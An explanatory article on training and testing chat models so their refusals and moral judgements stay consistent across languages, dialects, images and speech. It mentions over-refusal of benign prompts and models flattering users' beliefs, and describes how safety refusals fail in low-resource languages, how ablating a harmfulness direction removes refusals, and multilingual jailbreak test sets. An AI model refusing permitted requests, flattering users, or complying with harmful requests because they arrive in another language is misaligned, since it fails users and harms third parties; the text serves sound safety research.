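# Training a model to keep consistent values across languages, registers and modalities

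## Why the same request can get different answers

A chat model is a language model (a program that continues text) that developers have trained further to refuse some requests, help with the rest, and take some care over moral and political questions. Researchers call these dispositions, as they appear in the model's answers, its values. Developers teach them mostly through English text, but people also write to the model in Swahili, in slang or in two languages at once, speak to it, or send it a picture of a message. The model's judgement can then change even though the question is the same, and work on consistent values tries to prevent this.

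A request's form is its language, its register (the style of language that goes with a social setting, such as formal or casual) and its modality (text, image, speech or video). Matched variants are versions of a request that differ in form but have the same meaning and circumstances. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a model consistent across languages when its answers to such variants keep the same target property, such as refusing or taking a certain moral stance, though the wording can differ.

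Suppose one person asks how to read a partner's private messages secretly, and another asks how to recover their own deleted messages, a harmless request worded almost the same way. A third person asks what an adult child owes ageing parents, where nobody is in danger and the answer is a value judgement. Each question can arrive in formal English, in the casual mix of Hindi and English that many Indians use for texting ("yaar, partner ke messages chupke se kaise padhun?"), in Swahili, as a screenshot, or as a voice note, which makes fifteen prompts in total. A consistent model declines all five versions of the first request and helps with all five versions of the second. It is less obvious how much its five answers about parents should agree.

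Yong et al., Deng et al. and Wang et al. published the first measurements of weaker safety outside English in 2023. According to the summary in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), unsafe answers become more common as languages go from high-resource, with plenty of training text, to low-resource, with little.

### How a model gets its values

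The model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The pretrained model can write, but it has no settled way of handling the snooping request. It might continue with instructions, or with a forum argument about jealousy.

Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. They do this by reducing a loss, which for one example is −log P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

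An example answer shows what to do, but not what is wrong with the tempting alternative. For that, developers use preference data, pairs of answers to one prompt with the better one marked. In the older recipe a separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss can do the same job directly. Their method, DPO, minimises

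$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. For the snooping request, y_w could be a refusal and y_l a working set of instructions. The model being trained gives an answer y the probability π_θ(y | x), and a frozen copy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, gives it π_ref(y | x). The ratio of the two, ρ(y), measures how far training has moved the model towards or away from that answer. The number β scales the movements for both answers, and the difference between them is the margin in favour of y_w. The logistic function σ turns that margin into a value between 0 and 1, representing the probability that a person would choose y_w. The logarithm and the minus sign make the loss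 small when this probability is near 1, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset D.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the margin is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training makes the refusal ten times more likely and the instructions ten times less likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.46, σ gives 0.61 and the loss is 0.49, so further training on this pair can still change the model substantially. With β at 1, the same shift gives 0.99 and a loss of 0.01, so further training on this pair changes the model very little. A large β therefore keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

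Both losses are computed only on the prompts in the dataset. If all the prompts are in English, no term depends on how the model responds in Swahili. Bu and colleagues note that most safety training covers a handful of dominant languages. Training in English still changes behaviour in Swahili as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for both languages, and the size of the change depends on how much computation the two languages share.

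### What languages share inside the model

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. A model's representation of an input is the vector of internal activations it computes for that input. Researchers often use the vector at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

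Directions among these numbers can correspond to concepts, including moral ones. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, gave models pairs of texts, such as requests for a breakfast tutorial and a bomb tutorial. They subtracted one representation from the other, averaged the differences over many pairs, and used the resulting vector to classify new texts. This worked for seven concepts, including fairness and harmfulness, in many of the 16 languages they tried, and the concepts were clearest in the middle layers. However, the vectors for high-resource languages did not always align with those for low-resource languages.

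A common explanation for the role of the middle layers, summarized in *When Meanings Meet* (2026), is that the model maps the input language into a shared space of concepts, works on the concepts there, and maps the result into the output language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mixtures of five languages, broke their activations down into features, and counted how many languages activated each feature. Features in the middle layers were active in several languages, while those near the input and output were active mainly in one. The pattern appeared whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and even in a model trained on no English, so the shared space is not simply English.

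Some studies disagree with this account. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) finds language-specific information concentrated in the later half of Llama 3.1 8B and treats the early layers as shared. Martins and Dunn (2026) challenge the account more strongly in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* They trained a classifier to identify a sentence's language, out of about 200, from its representation in Llama 3.2 1B. Its F-score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. At every layer, translations of one sentence were also closer to other sentences in their own language than to each other. These results do not rule out shared concepts, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge, and a vector of 2,048 numbers can encode both meaning and language. But they make sharing a matter of degree. When training attaches a rule to the English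 representation of an idea, the Swahili representation is nearby, but how near varies.

### Images and speech

A language model trained on text cannot take in pixels or sound waves directly. Developers usually add an encoder, a separate network that turns the image or recording into vectors, and a small connector that fits those vectors to the language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a design in which the encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image, the connector converts each vector into the format of the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes them as if they were words. Training updates only the connector in this design. Many developers then tune the connector and the language model together on image instructions, a two-stage procedure that *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) sets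 out.

Speech is added in much the same way. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), for instance, describes connecting an audio encoder to the model by training a light adapter on speech recognition alone. That task trains the adapter to preserve the words a person spoke, but it doesn't directly train it to represent a spoken snooping request like the typed one along the directions that matter for refusal. Later instruction training may reduce some of the difference. Still, the screenshot and the voice note are rather like the request in Swahili, because little or none of the value training used inputs in those forms.

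### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose the model refuses the snooping request in formal English but answers it in Swahili. It may have misunderstood the Swahili request. It may have understood the request without triggering the behaviour it learned for the English version (a missed trigger). Or, if a good answer takes more than a stock refusal, it may have worked out the right answer but been unable to put it into Swahili (a failure of expression). These failures can look alike from the outside and can occur together, but they need different fixes.

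Misreading is easiest to see in mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons mostly in English, the same problems in ten languages. On the easiest set, the model got 96.5% right in English and 29.3% in Swahili. When they placed a correct English translation at the start of the model's reasoning, its Swahili score rose to 88.0%, so most of the gap came from misreading the problems. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) disputes that misreading explains the whole gap, having found that the gap grows at each stage of a solution, from picking up the numbers to the final result. Misreading would cause part of that growth anyway, since one wrong number makes the steps that depend on it wrong too.

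Tokenization is one cause of inconsistent answers. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers then had to reassemble. The harm in the snooping request depends on one word, "secretly" (or "chupke se"), and on whose messages they are. A model that loses either detail has in effect received the benign version of the request.

The case for missed triggers rests largely on a study by Aziz and colleagues of three open models in 23 languages. They averaged the representations of harmful prompts and of harmless ones in ten high-resource languages and took the difference as a harmfulness direction. Removing this direction from the activations at a middle layer nearly abolished refusals in one model and cut them to below 15% in the other two, so refusal depends on it. In low-resource languages, the models refused only 43.9% of harmful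 prompts, even though scores along the same direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well. The harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages, below the range where refusal starts. Artificially adding more of the direction restored many refusals.

That result may have depended on the test's harmless prompts being plainly harmless. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They trained a classifier on English representations and applied it to nine other languages. The table gives its scores on Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance.

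| Language | Plainly harmless prompts | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model gave similar results. Poor translation does not explain the losses well, because the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were of about equal quality and Telugu lost five to ten times as much. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper's description of its look-alike set is confused and at one point calls the harmful half safe. The main point still holds and applies directly to the running example. Telling a snooping request from a recipe shows little, because the model has to tell it from a benign request that looks similar. In Swahili, that distinction is blurred before any question of triggering arises. The Hindi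 score is more reassuring, but it comes from machine-translated Hindi, not the mixture people type.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili usually kept less than a tenth of the English refusal signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. They suspect a missed trigger, partly because literal and culturally adapted versions of a prompt had nearly the same representation. This is weak evidence, because two phrasings in one language could have similar representations even if the model hasn't grasped what is harmful about either. On present evidence, missed triggers are real, but some of the failures described as missed triggers are probably subtle misreadings.

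Failures of expression occur in the last layers of the network. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, asked two models to translate single words into 36 languages and decoded their intermediate layers. Often these layers contained the right concept in English or another major language, but the last layers failed to turn it into the target language. Such failures made up more than half of all errors for 65% of language pairs in one model and 78% in the other. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found a similar pattern for facts. In a larger Llama model, agreement across languages recovered from the middle layers onwards, then dropped at the last one. They suggest that similar representations may be necessary but not sufficient for consistent answers.

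Kang and colleagues found almost no loss at the writing stage, but the answers in their tests were mostly numbers and multiple-choice letters, which hardly test writing. Refusals do not test it much either, because they are only a sentence or two and a model can learn them by rote. The question about ageing parents needs several paragraphs that weigh duty against a person's own life. A model can understand the request and apply the trained behaviour, yet still write a thin or clumsy answer in Swahili when it would have written a good one in English.

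## Deciding what must stay the same and what may change

Before developers can train a model's Swahili answers to match its English ones, they have to write down which features must match and which may differ, because "roughly the same answer" is too vague to train on or test. For example, a good refusal might take one line in English and three in Swahili, and advice about ageing parents can draw on different proverbs in each language.

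### The property that has to match

According to Bu and colleagues, earlier work required the same output for questions with the same meaning. Their target property is a looser standard, and the developer has to choose it. If the developer chooses "refuses" for the snooping request, a curt refusal in Swahili and a considerate one in English count as consistent. They may count as inconsistent if the property is "refuses and suggests talking to the partner".

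Bu and colleagues apply the definition both to whole test sets and to single queries. Across a test set, the model's score in each language, such as its share of safe answers, should vary little from one language to the next. For a query q asked in m languages, they compute pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of answers that show the same property:

$$\text{PAG}(q)=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[\pi_i=\pi_j]$$

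Here π_i is the label of the answer in language i, for instance "safe" or "unsafe". The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when two labels match and 0 when they differ, and the fraction in front divides by the number of pairs. The formula also works for registers and modalities. If the model refuses the snooping request in four of its five forms and answers the fifth, in Swahili, six of the ten pairs agree and the score is 0.6.

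The test-set figure can hide inconsistent treatment of individual requests. Suppose a model refuses only the first five of ten harmful requests in English and only the other five in Swahili. Its refusal rate is 50% in both languages, so the variance is zero, yet it treats all ten requests differently in the two languages. Pairwise agreement would detect this, but it would not detect behavior that is consistently harmful. A model that explains how to spy on a partner in all five forms would score a perfect 1.

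### Two relations and a penalty

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a scheme that covers languages along with many other kinds of consistency. Their complaint is that standard training judges the answers to each prompt alone, as the losses for fine-tuning and DPO do. Every answer can then look reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when someone lays several side by side. In their scheme, a relation R is true when two inputs count as equivalent, and a relation S is true when two outputs count as the same. A penalty φ connects them:

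$$\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)=\mathbb{1}[R(x_1,x_2)\rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)]-1$$

The arrow means "if R, then S". When the inputs are equivalent, φ is 0 if the outputs are the same and −1 if they differ. When the inputs are not equivalent, the rule doesn't apply and φ is 0. A developer can add φ to an ordinary training objective 𝓛 by maximising 𝓛 + λ𝔼[φ], where λ sets how much consistency counts relative to 𝓛.

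For the three requests in the running example, the relations could look like this.

| Request | R is true when both prompts | S is true when both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner's messages secretly | ask how to read another adult's private messages without that adult knowing, and give the same facts about the situation | decline to give a working method |
| Recovering one's own deleted messages | ask how to restore messages on the user's own phone, and name the same kind of phone | give steps that would work |
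| What an adult child owes ageing parents | ask for a view on that duty, and give the same facts about the family, country and beliefs | make the same factual claims, cover the same main considerations, and lean the same way or not at all |

R has to be false between the first row and the second, however similar the wording. If a translator drops "chupke se" from the Hindi-English version, the translation matches the harmless request, and training the model to treat it like the English original will teach the model to refuse a harmless request. Training on badly chosen pairs can also teach the model to ignore cues it needs.

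The first two rows set a standard for each answer as well as requiring the answers to agree. If a relation required only agreement, five sets of spying instructions would satisfy it, and so would five refusals to help someone recover their own messages. Pres and colleagues recognise that a model can satisfy a consistency rule by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency training with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model drifts from where it started.

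Critics could say that the scheme only moves the hard part into choosing R and S. Pres and colleagues reply that people and models find it much easier to judge whether two answers agree than to write the right answer. This is convincing for refusals but less so for the third row, where a judge has to decide whether two essays lean the same way, perhaps in a language it reads poorly. The exercise is useful even when it is hard, because a developer who can't fill in the third row doesn't yet know what the model should do.

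Pres and colleagues distinguish invariance, where changing the input leaves the output the same, from equivariance, where it changes the output in a corresponding way. If the snooping request is translated into Swahili, the model should still refuse (invariance), but it should do so in Swahili (equivariance). Both rules can therefore apply to different features of the same answer.

### Legitimate variation

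Pres and colleagues do not want perfectly consistent models, and they warn that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it should respond to context. One of their examples concerns a user's background. If a chat history reveals a different background that has no bearing on the question, the model's answers should have about the same distribution as before. The same idea works for form:

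$$P(T\mid m,c,f)=P(T\mid m,c)$$

T is the target property, m is what the user is asking, c is the circumstances that matter, such as country, age or danger, and f is the form of the request. Once the model knows the circumstances, the form should make no further difference to T. Often the model doesn't know them, and the form can then be evidence. For example, a recording of an eleven-year-old's voice can suggest the speaker's age when the typed words would not. Variation is legitimate when the form reveals something true about the circumstances that is relevant to the answer.

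The question about ageing parents shows how easily language and country get mixed up. India has a law that lets elderly parents claim maintenance from their adult children, so a full answer to someone in India should probably mention it. The mixture of Hindi and English makes India more likely, but people in London write that way too, and an English court wouldn't apply the Indian law to them. The legal part of the answer should depend on the user's country, and the language is only a clue to which country that is.

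| Part of the answer | May it change? | What it should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Reply language | Yes | The language the user writes in or asks for |
| Politeness and tone | Yes | The register, and the forms of address the language has |
| Statements about local law | Yes | Where the user is |
| Emergency numbers | Yes | Where the user is |
| Extra care, such as simpler wording or an offer of help | Yes | Signs that the user is a child or in distress |
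| Whether the model assists secret surveillance | No | What the user wants to do, to whom, and whether that person knows |
| Honesty | No | Tact can affect the wording, but never whether a statement is true |
| Respect for the user | No | Only the outward signs of respect differ |

Politeness and respect need separate rows because languages express respect differently. A Hindi speaker has to choose between "aap" and the more familiar "tum" for "you", a choice that modern English does not offer. A casual reply to a casual message can be respectful, but it is disrespectful to explain things more slowly, or to suspect worse motives, because the user writes in dialect.

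The row on care for a child or a distressed user is the hardest to apply, because the evidence is often poor. Some adults have high voices, and many type like teenagers. Weak signs can justify adding something to an answer, but the model needs much better evidence to leave something out, because a mistake there can do more harm. An adult who gets a helpline number or plainer words without needing them loses little, but one who is refused medical information because of their voice may be harmed.

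### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that describe how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as described.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules. OpenAI can vary system rules, for example by the user's age. Developer and user instructions rank below these, and guidelines rank lowest. A model can set guidelines aside because of context alone. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localization may override guidelines but nothing above them, except where the law requires it. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to do the same, but doesn't require it.

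OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets limits on localizing ChatGPT for countries that want their own version. Localization may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires something to be left out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI was already testing a version for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching methods.

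OpenAI also has a rule that, by default, only unquoted plain text in a message counts as an instruction. Images and quoted text carry no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it to them. The rule is meant to stop a malicious web page or picture from taking control of the model, but it also affects which prompts count as matched variants. Someone who uploads a screenshot of the snooping question without comment may want a translation, or advice on how to reply to the friend who sent it. The screenshot is equivalent to the typed request only if the user makes clear that they are asking the question themselves. Read literally, the rule also covers voice notes, since OpenAI classes audio with images as multimodal data, but a voice assistant must treat its user's speech as a request.

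In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They keep a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as those on weapons capable of mass casualties, and ask the model to weigh everything else. The values it should weigh include freedom from undue surveillance, equal and fair treatment, and the right to information. They also consider it a fault to misjudge a request as harmful because of "superficial features". These passages don't mention languages or dialects, but it is easy to read slang as a superficial feature. One example close to the question of reply language is that a user probably wants the model to stay in the programming language they are already using, even if they never say so.

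Askell and Carlsmith set a stricter standard of honesty than most human customs. They treat honesty as close to an absolute rule and ask the model to avoid even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. Many people consider such lies good manners, though expectations vary from place to place. The constitution therefore limits how much can change under the politeness row of the table. In a language with elaborate courtesies, the model can soften its criticism of someone's poem as much as is customary, so long as it doesn't say the poem is good when it thinks otherwise.

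Neither document specifically mentions the snooping request. OpenAI's absolute prohibitions cover mass surveillance but not one person reading another's phone, and Anthropic's do not mention surveillance. OpenAI does commit to protecting privacy, and Askell and Carlsmith leave room for judgement with the word "undue". A parent checking a six-year-old's tablet is an easy exception. Customs differ on whether couples should share their passcodes, but couples who do are not acting secretly, so a developer can avoid settling that question by writing "without that adult knowing" into R. Askell and Carlsmith accept that relying on judgement makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. This makes consistency across forms harder to test, because a tester can check a written rule in twenty languages but has no answer to check against when the instruction is "weigh these values".

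### Hard cases

Some requests are lawful in one country but not in another. Germany makes it a crime to record a phone call secretly, while in much of the United States one participant may record a call without telling the other. If someone asks in German how to do it, the language suggests Germany, but the user could also be in Austria or Texas. If they say they live in Texas, they should get the same answer as an English speaker there. If they don't say where they live, the model can explain that the law differs and ask. It should do the same in English, rather than assume the user is American. The snooping request is different because the reason for refusing is the partner's privacy, which still applies in a country whose law permits snooping.

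Laws can also require things that the model's developers think are wrong, such as silence about a government's crimes. OpenAI's exception for legal compliance allows the substance of an answer to change, and the main safeguard is the notice, which at least lets the user know that something is missing. The law that applies should depend on where the company offers the service, not on the user's language, so there is no reason to give a Russian speaker in Berlin the answers that Russian law requires.

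The word "fag" is an everyday name for a cigarette in Britain and a slur against gay men in the United States. A British user who asks where to buy fags at midnight is looking for a shop that sells cigarettes. The American matched variant of that question uses the word "cigarettes", and R holds between the two even though one contains a word on many lists of slurs. Conversely, two messages with the same spelling may not be equivalent if the word has different senses in them. When the model writes something for other people, their dialect matters too. It could use the word in dialogue for a novel set in Leeds but should avoid it on a sign for a smoking area in Boston, whichever dialect the user writes in.

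Spanish is an official language in twenty countries, so a user who writes in Spanish that someone has collapsed could need one of many emergency numbers, such as 112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico or 123 in Colombia. Mexico has the most speakers, but a model that always guessed Mexico would often be wrong, because only about a quarter of the world's native speakers live there. The user's vocabulary may narrow the range, and so may the phone's settings if the model can see them. Otherwise, the model should ask which country the user is in and, because time matters, list the most likely numbers by country in the same message. The numbers may vary, but users should get usable help equally quickly, which is consistent with OpenAI's promise of easy access to safety-critical information in its consumer products.

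Adapting to a user's age can conflict with the aim of not guessing about people. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, and a model that follows them has to know or estimate who is a teenager. Slang is poor evidence of age because it also varies with region, class and ethnicity. A model that relied on it would treat many adults as teenagers, and would do so more often for some groups than others. An age the user has given is much better evidence, and it should have the same effect whether they write in formal Hindi or in the mix of languages they use with friends.

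### One set of values or many

In most of these cases, the right answer depends on a fact that the model could in principle learn. The question about ageing parents is harder, because two people who know all the facts can still disagree. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) describes two ways a model might behave on such questions. It could have one set of values in every language, like a polyglot, or different values in different languages, like a multitude of monolingual models that share a program. Researchers and developers disagree about which to aim for. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) argue in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* that the choice depends on the domain. Where people can check an answer against something external, differences between languages are normally errors. Where moral judgements rest on culture, they think uniformity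 may itself be a distortion.

The case for the same values everywhere is strongest when someone outside the conversation could get hurt. A woman in Nairobi has the same interest in keeping her messages private as a woman in London, whatever language her partner uses to ask for help reading them. Consistency also makes rules harder to evade, since anyone with a translation tool can choose the language of a request. A rule that holds in English but fails in Swahili protects people mainly from users who don't try another language. Even on caring for ageing parents, it would be odd for a model to tell a bilingual person that they owe their mother a home when they ask in one language and a weekly phone call when they ask in the other.

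Developers teach values mostly in English, so making a model's values uniform across languages could export English-language norms to people who had no say in them. Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's moral answers already fit Western populations best. Askell and Carlsmith have a related worry, that a model talking with so many people could make their views more alike. It helps if the model describes the considerations and leaves the verdict to the user, but an answer that begins with "setting boundaries" and doesn't reach family duty until the fourth paragraph still takes a position.

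Others would fit the model's values to each language community. A community's texts contain its moral understanding, so it seems natural for a model working in Swahili to draw on what Swahili speakers have written. Vicario and colleagues call this the intuitive hypothesis. If it held, a Swahili speaker asking about their parents would get advice that made sense to the rest of the family, which matters when the family has to live with the result.

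Language is a poor proxy for culture. Kenyans and Tanzanians share Swahili, as do Muslims and Christians, and people from more than one community write messages that mix Hindi and English. Vicario and colleagues compute one model score per language for each survey question, so two countries surveyed only in the same language get identical model scores, however much their people differ. People within a community also disagree, and a daughter who knows what her relatives think may ask a chatbot because she wants to hear something else. Developers also cannot make a model fit local cultures by leaving its existing differences between languages alone. Translated text in the training data and unequal digitization can distort what the model learns about a community, and GPT-4o-mini's answers varied by language without matching those of the local populations.

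A compromise is to keep a stable core and let manners and local norms vary, which is roughly OpenAI's published policy. A developer can then be strict about spying and relaxed about forms of address, without deciding what all Swahili speakers believe. However, developers may disagree about what belongs in the core. OpenAI protects the balance of facts, but the question about parents depends on the balance between duty and independence, which is not a fact. One developer could count the emphasis on duty as a local norm, and another could count it as part of the core. The people who decide will usually work at the company that makes the model, so the worry about exported norms remains, on a smaller scale. The same problem arises in politics. Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to keep its opinions on contested political topics, such as abortion, to itself, but topics that divide one country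 can be settled in another. A single worldwide list of contested topics would probably reflect the arguments of the country where its authors live.

The remaining option is to let users choose. In the version Pres and colleagues describe, each user supplies a profile with an associated set of principles. Users with the same profile should get answers that agree in content and follow those principles. Users with different profiles should each get answers that follow their own principles, and where the two sets prescribe different behaviour, neither answer should satisfy the other user's principles. Pres and colleagues say the profile should come from the user, or from preferences the user has agreed to share, and that developers should not infer it from protected attributes. Guessing a user's values from their language comes close to such inference, because language is closely tied to ethnicity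 and national origin.

Their condition for different profiles may be too strong. Suppose one user's principles stress duty to parents and another's stress independence. A thoughtful answer might satisfy both, but the rule would penalise it for not taking sides. A more basic objection is that a user's profile can't determine how other people should be treated. A user may say that spouses should have no secrets and ask for help spying on their own spouse, who may not agree. The rule also risks encouraging flattery. Pres and colleagues themselves count it as inconsistency when a model's answers shift towards a user's beliefs on a question those beliefs don't affect. A user's religion can properly shape advice about family duty, but it shouldn't change the model's account of what the law requires.

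A fixed core combined with values that the user states seems the most defensible choice, because it doesn't use language as a proxy for anything else. But most people will never fill in a profile, so developers still need a default for the question about parents. A reasonable default is for the model to present the same considerations with the same emphasis in all five forms, and to give a verdict only if the user asks for one. If the user explains that in their family the eldest son takes the parents in, the model can reason from that, and it should do so in the same way whether the user types this in English or says it in a Swahili voice note.

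## Building matched tests and scoring them

After deciding which answers should agree, a developer has to test whether they do. This requires matched variants that differ only in form, which are hard to produce. A bad translation, chance, or a judge that is weaker in one of the languages can create a gap between two languages that looks like a difference in the model's values.

### Choosing requests and writing variants

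A test needs harmful requests, a harmless request with almost the same wording as each harmful one, and value questions such as the one about ageing parents. Without the harmless requests, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Published test sets sometimes contain harmless requests by accident. MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 supposedly harmful prompts in ten languages, includes a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card online. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model asked to rate the prompts classed 45 as benign or mostly harmless. A model that refuses these prompts is over-refusing, but it gets the same credit as it would for refusing a dangerous request.

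Translation is the cheapest way to make variants and keeps them matched, but translated prompts can sound unlike anything people type. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, instead had models write new prompts directly in 12 European languages, working from one list of crimes and writing styles. The Polish and Latvian prompts are then different requests, so testers can compare average scores but not individual answers. A good compromise is to give native speakers a brief, such as the developer's definition of equivalent prompts, rather than an English sentence, and have them phrase the request as a real user might. Some researchers instead fill slots in a template, which keeps the facts fixed.

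If the developer will also train on such prompts, all variants of a request must go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the model can be trained on a request in Spanish and tested on the same request in Portuguese. Old test sets carry a similar risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, points out that most multilingual sets are translations of older English ones, so a model that was trained on the English prompts has an advantage on the translations. The brief recommends keeping test sets private and renewing them regularly.

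Ten languages, four registers and three modalities make 120 variants of each request, so 300 requests with ten answers per variant would mean 360,000 answers per model. Changing one feature at a time, starting from formal typed English, takes only 15 variants per request but leaves out combinations such as slang in Swahili. A useful compromise from software testing is to cover every pair of values. Pairing every language with every register takes 40 variants, and rotating the modality among those 40 can also pair each language and each register with all three modalities. This takes a third as many variants as the full grid. It still misses most three-way combinations, such as Swahili slang in a voice note, so testers should add the ones that users often send or that attackers are likely to try.

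The list of languages needs limits too. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for a wider group, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate attacks should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can pick any language, including one with few speakers.

### Checking that the meaning survived

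Before testing a model on any variant, native speakers should compare it with the brief to check that it asks for the same thing, is equally dangerous, and is worded as someone might really write it. Machine translation back into English is a cheap first filter and may reveal that a phrase such as "chupke se" (Hindi for "secretly") is missing. It can't replace a native speaker, because translation software can turn an awkward or ambiguous sentence into a clear one.

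One check by native speakers may not be enough. Native speakers had already verified MultiJail, but when Zhang and colleagues asked others to rate 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, the new raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. In one prompt, hot-wiring a car had been mistranslated as warming it. If a model explains how to warm a car, a careless scorer will record an inconsistency even though the model has done nothing wrong.

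To find such prompts, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. They modelled the probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L as

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ is its particular strength or weakness in the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. τ is the difficulty of this prompt in this language that the other terms don't explain. Suppose α is 1, θ is 2, γ is 0.5, and β and δ are 0. The model answers safely 82% of the time if τ is 0, but only 50% of the time if τ is 1.5. A large τ is a reason to check that translation first.

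Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though bad translations did produce some of the most extreme differences between languages. Six of the 50 largest values came from severely mistranslated prompts, compared with about two expected by chance. Even an accurate translation does not always make two prompts equivalent. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or an American slur.

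### Sampling the answers and sorting them

A chat model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got a refusal on some runs and partial or full help on others. A tester who compared one answer in English with one in Swahili could easily mistake this instability for an effect of language.

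Larsen recommends one sample when the model always picks the most likely word, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when the test pools several temperatures. Low-resource languages probably need more samples than these English results suggest. Zhang and colleagues, who took ten samples per setting, found that models were less certain in those languages.

The next step is to classify the answers. The usual measure is the unsafe-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, which many papers call the attack success rate. Some papers also count invalid answers, meaning garbled or irrelevant ones, so the failure rate they report can be high even when few answers are harmful. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to carry its English refusals over to other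 languages. On MultiJail's Swahili prompts, its failure rate fell from 94.92% to 63.81%, of which 57.14 percentage points were invalid answers and 6.67 were unsafe ones.

The model gave 180 invalid answers, 21 unsafe ones and 114 safe ones. Qin and colleagues report that it reasoned safely in English but then failed to write a valid answer in Swahili, so this is mainly a failure of expression, and more training on refusals would do little to fix it. The 6.67% unsafe rate makes the model look safer than it is, because the total includes invalid answers, and garbled text is not a refusal. Of the 135 answers that made sense, 21 were unsafe, or about 16%.

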